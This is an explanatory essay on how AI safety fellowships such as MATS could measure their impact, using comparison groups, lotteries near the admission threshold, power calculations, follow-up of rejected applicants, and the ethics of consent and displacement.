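An early rationality camp, which taught people to reason and make decisions better, came close to a proper test. Its organisers discussed admitting people at random but decided to take the 25 applicants they most wanted and to randomise a later event if the first went well. They compared the participants with people who had passed the first screen but failed the last one. They also noted which rejected applicants had come closest to admission, to check whether these resembled the participants more than the other rejected applicants did.

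In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of these camps, randomly admitted 15 applicants to a workshop and kept 17 as a comparison group. A year later it found no clear effect on income, happiness or exercise. With groups that small, an effect would have had to be about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected. For income, that could mean raising an average earner above five out of six people.

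CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* went back to a design without a comparison group, surveying people a week before a workshop and about a year after it. This gave CFAR more participants to study, but a before-and-after survey can't separate the workshop's effects from changes that would have happened that year anyway.

### The argument over whether fellowships work

In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety examined the public claims of 17 of the field's talent programmes, which together had received at least $70 million. None had published any comparison group or set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims.

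MATS states that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, published about two years earlier, reports a survey that fewer than half of the alumni answered. Of the respondents, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The specialist suspects that such motivated people might have entered the field anyway.

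Comparing MATS alumni, 75% of whom work in the field, with similar applicants MATS rejected would show how much difference the programme made. If 70% of the rejected applicants also worked in the field, the programme would have changed very little for its fellows, but if only 30% did, it would have changed a great deal. A survey of fellows can't show this, because they can only guess what they would have done without the programme.

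The specialist proposed comparing applicants just above the acceptance threshold with those just below it, as researchers did with Danish universities. The main measure of success would be whether applicants were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Programmes already hold the scores, and careers are mostly visible on public profiles, so the comparison wouldn't require changing any cohort. However, the design needs a score that determines admission, and at MATS each mentor ranks applicants in the last decision. The design would work better at the stage where the composite score determines the outcome.

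A member of MATS's staff replied that MATS mainly wants to speed up careers, and that it counts a person who enters the field a year sooner as a success even if they would have got there alone. The staff member added that MATS's most important results, such as new research organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that its main funder had studied its effects in detail without publishing the results. The specialist answered that speed is easy to measure by comparing how long fellows and near misses take to find their first job in the field. An unpublished study, however good, does not help an applicant or another funder.

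Someone who selects participants for shorter courses objected that near misses are the wrong people to study. In their experience, a course for 15 people is run mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and no rejected applicant is comparable to those three. The specialist replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both claims are plausible, but comparing applicants near the threshold, or choosing among them by lottery, couldn't settle either one, because the programme never rejects its best applicants.

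A harder problem is that fellows and rejected applicants compete for the same jobs. Suppose 20 people apply for a fellowship with ten places, and the field has ten jobs. If seven fellows and three rejected applicants get the jobs, the programme seems to have raised its fellows' chance of a job by 40 percentage points. But employers would have filled the same ten jobs without it, perhaps with people nearly as good. To learn whether the field gained, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

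Talent programmes can be tested in randomised trials. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) offered mentoring and help with application costs to randomly chosen high-achieving Africans applying to graduate school. The offer nearly doubled enrolment in Europe or North America, from 16% in the comparison group. Random selection meant the researchers could attribute the increase to the programme. Detecting a rise from 16% to 30% takes about 140 people in each group, more than most AI safety fellowships admit in a year.

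### What six reserved places would show

Suppose a fellowship wants to test its selection rule. If its chosen fellows succeed 60% of the time and people drawn at random from the rejected pool would succeed 40% of the time, it needs about 95 people in each group to detect the difference.

The number comes from how much two percentages vary by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

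√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n) = √(0.48 / n)

An observed difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.2 equal to 2.8 × √(0.48 / n) gives an n of about 95.

A programme has many more ordinary fellows than fellows drawn by lot, which helps a little. With four ordinary fellows for every drawn one, it needs about 59 drawn fellows and 236 ordinary ones. A programme that takes 30 fellows twice a year, six of them by lot each time, would reach those numbers in about five years.

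| After | Drawn by lot | Chosen as usual | Margin of error on the difference | Chance of detecting 60% against 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cohort | 6 | 24 | 44 points | 14% |
| One year | 12 | 48 | 31 points | 24% |
| Three years | 36 | 144 | 18 points | 59% |
| Five years | 60 | 240 | 14 points | 81% |

After a year, a typical result would be five successes among the 12 drawn by lot and 29 among the 48 chosen by the programme's rule. From that result, the programme couldn't tell whether its rule was very good, slightly worse than a lottery, or somewhere in between.

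One year is enough only if chosen fellows and the rejected pool have very different success rates. If chosen fellows succeeded 70% of the time and the rejected pool only 15%, a year would almost certainly show the difference. If none of the 12 randomly accepted candidates succeeded, the rate in the rejected pool would probably be below 25%, and the programme could be fairly confident that it was not rejecting half of its best people.

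In a young field, applicants and selection rules can change a lot in the five years it takes to run ten cohorts. The number of MATS applicants more than doubled between the seventh and tenth cohorts, and MATS changed its selection process in both the ninth and the tenth. A result pooled over ten cohorts would describe the average of several selection rules, most of them abandoned. The programme can reduce this problem by keeping every application in full, so that it can test its newest rule on everyone it has ever admitted by lot.

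It also helps to choose an outcome that can be measured soon and is not judged by the people who selected the fellows. Mentors know whom they chose, so their ratings are a poor measure of fellows admitted at random. A panel could instead mark each fellow's final research project without knowing how the fellow got in.

### Drawing lots near the threshold

A programme can give up less cohort quality by filling the reserved places from marginal candidates. It accepts its top 24 as usual and draws the last six at random from the people ranked 25th to 42nd. If its ranking in that band is mostly noise, the draw barely lowers the quality of the cohort. There is some reason to think the ranking is that noisy, because when one senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers again with hindsight, the ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest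 performers had at first been rated below average.

As in a grant lottery, comparing the six winners with the 12 losers shows how much marginal candidates gain from acceptance. It cannot show whether the selection rule overlooks talent among the hundreds of people ranked lower. It also gives only weak evidence about whether rank matters within the band, because the band covers only a narrow range of ranks.

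To detect an increase from 40% to 60% in the share working in the field, the programme would need about 71 winners and 142 losers, which would take 12 cohorts. If MATS had put its last 30 offers in summer 2026 into a draw with the 63 people on its waiting list, that one cohort would have produced 30 winners and 63 losers, so three such cohorts would be enough.

Six small programmes could reach 12 cohorts in one year by pooling their results, provided that they agreed on the outcome and calculated the difference between winners and losers within each programme before averaging. Adding up the totals instead can produce a false effect. Suppose that neither of two programmes has any effect. In programme A, 50 of 100 applicants in the band win a place, and 70% of both winners and losers later work in the field. In programme B, only 10 of 100 win, and 30% of each group later work in the field.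 Added together, 38 of 60 winners (63%) and 62 of 140 losers (44%) work in the field, an apparent gain of 19 points, because most of the winners come from programme A, which has the stronger applicants. Averaging the differences within each programme gives the right answer, zero.

### Following up the rejected

A programme that will not admit applicants at random can still find out what happened to the people it rejected. One suggestion in the 2026 debate was to pay rejected applicants $50 each to answer a short survey. Surveying 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place would cost MATS $5,000, about a ninth of the combined $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing it gives each fellow. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, published an impact assessment in response to the debate and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

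Rejected applicants have little reason to reply to a survey. If 30 of 100 reply and 18 of those work in the field, the true figure for the 100 could be anything from 18% to 88%. Differences in who replies can also make a programme appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that half of the former fellows and half of the rejected applicants work in the field. Among the fellows, 70% of those in the field reply, but only 30% of the others do, perhaps because they feel they have let the programme down. Among the rejected applicants, 20% reply whether or not they work in the field. Then 70% of the fellows who reply work in the field, compared with 50% of the rejected applicants who reply.

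Looking people up on public profiles avoids most of this, and it works the same way for both groups. Whoever does it should decide what counts as an AI safety job before starting. Someone else should first remove the fellowship from each profile, since it would show who had been accepted.

Rejected applicants can also reapply or try one of the many other programmes. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* records that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. If half of the people who lose a draw join an equally good fellowship, a true effect of 20 points looks like one of 10, and the study needs about 385 people in each group instead of 95. The study then measures how much better this fellowship is than the available alternatives. A funder may want to know that, but the measure will make every programme in a crowded field look weak.

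### Mentors, consent and the people displaced

The MATS staff member's main objection to random admission was that the mentors are volunteers. They choose their own fellows, the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants, and good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. On this view, admitting six fellows nobody chose would waste the mentors' time, which is the programme's most valuable resource, and might drive some mentors away. The objection is strong if the programme draws from all rejected applicants, but much weaker if it draws only from those near the threshold. Everyone on the MATS waiting list was there because at least one mentor had ranked them. A programme can ask each mentor to name everyone they would be happy to supervise and draw only from those names. It then learns nothing about applicants no mentor wanted, unless a few mentors volunteer to take one.

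The staff member also objected that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, every cohort matters and a slightly weaker one could do lasting harm. The specialist replied that urgency was a reason to look back at old applicants, which weakens no cohort. Urgency also makes it more harmful to keep using a bad selection rule. Suppose the people displaced by six reserved places would have succeeded 55% of the time and those chosen at random succeed 40% of the time. The programme loses an average of 0.9 successes per cohort, or nine over the ten cohorts it needs for a clear result. If the result helps it raise the success rate of its 60 fellows a year from 60% to 65%, it gains three successes a year and recovers the loss in three years. It does not recover the loss if it learns nothing it can use.

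An applicant ranked 27th of 30 might lose a place that could have started a career because the programme is testing its selection process. Some participants in the debate thought this unfair, especially for a leading fellowship at a critical point in someone's life. Others answered that when the ranking near the threshold is mostly noise, that applicant's place already depends on luck, such as which reviewer read the form, and an announced lottery at least makes that luck explicit. One suggested giving those who lose the draw a certificate saying they had qualified for it, which would preserve some of the value of being selected. The argument about luck doesn't apply when the programme accepts applicants from far down the list, because it then has good reason to believe that the person displaced is better than the replacement. The programme can avoid displacing anyone by adding places for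 the experiment, if it has the money and a willing mentor for each.

Those who win a place by lot could also be worse off. Leaving a job and moving to another city for three months of research that goes badly is worse than an unsuccessful interview. A fellowship does not need to hide the purpose of its experiment, as the Air Forces did from their pilots in 1943. It can tell all applicants in advance that it fills a few places by lot, without telling the people chosen, or the panel that marks their work, which places those were. Applicants who dislike the idea can then apply elsewhere, although the field has few places.

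Following up rejected applicants raises a question of consent, because they gave the programme their details to be considered for a place, not to have their careers studied. The specialist advised programmes to ask past applicants for permission or document a legal justification, and not to publish any individual's results. For future rounds, a consent box on the application form would be enough.
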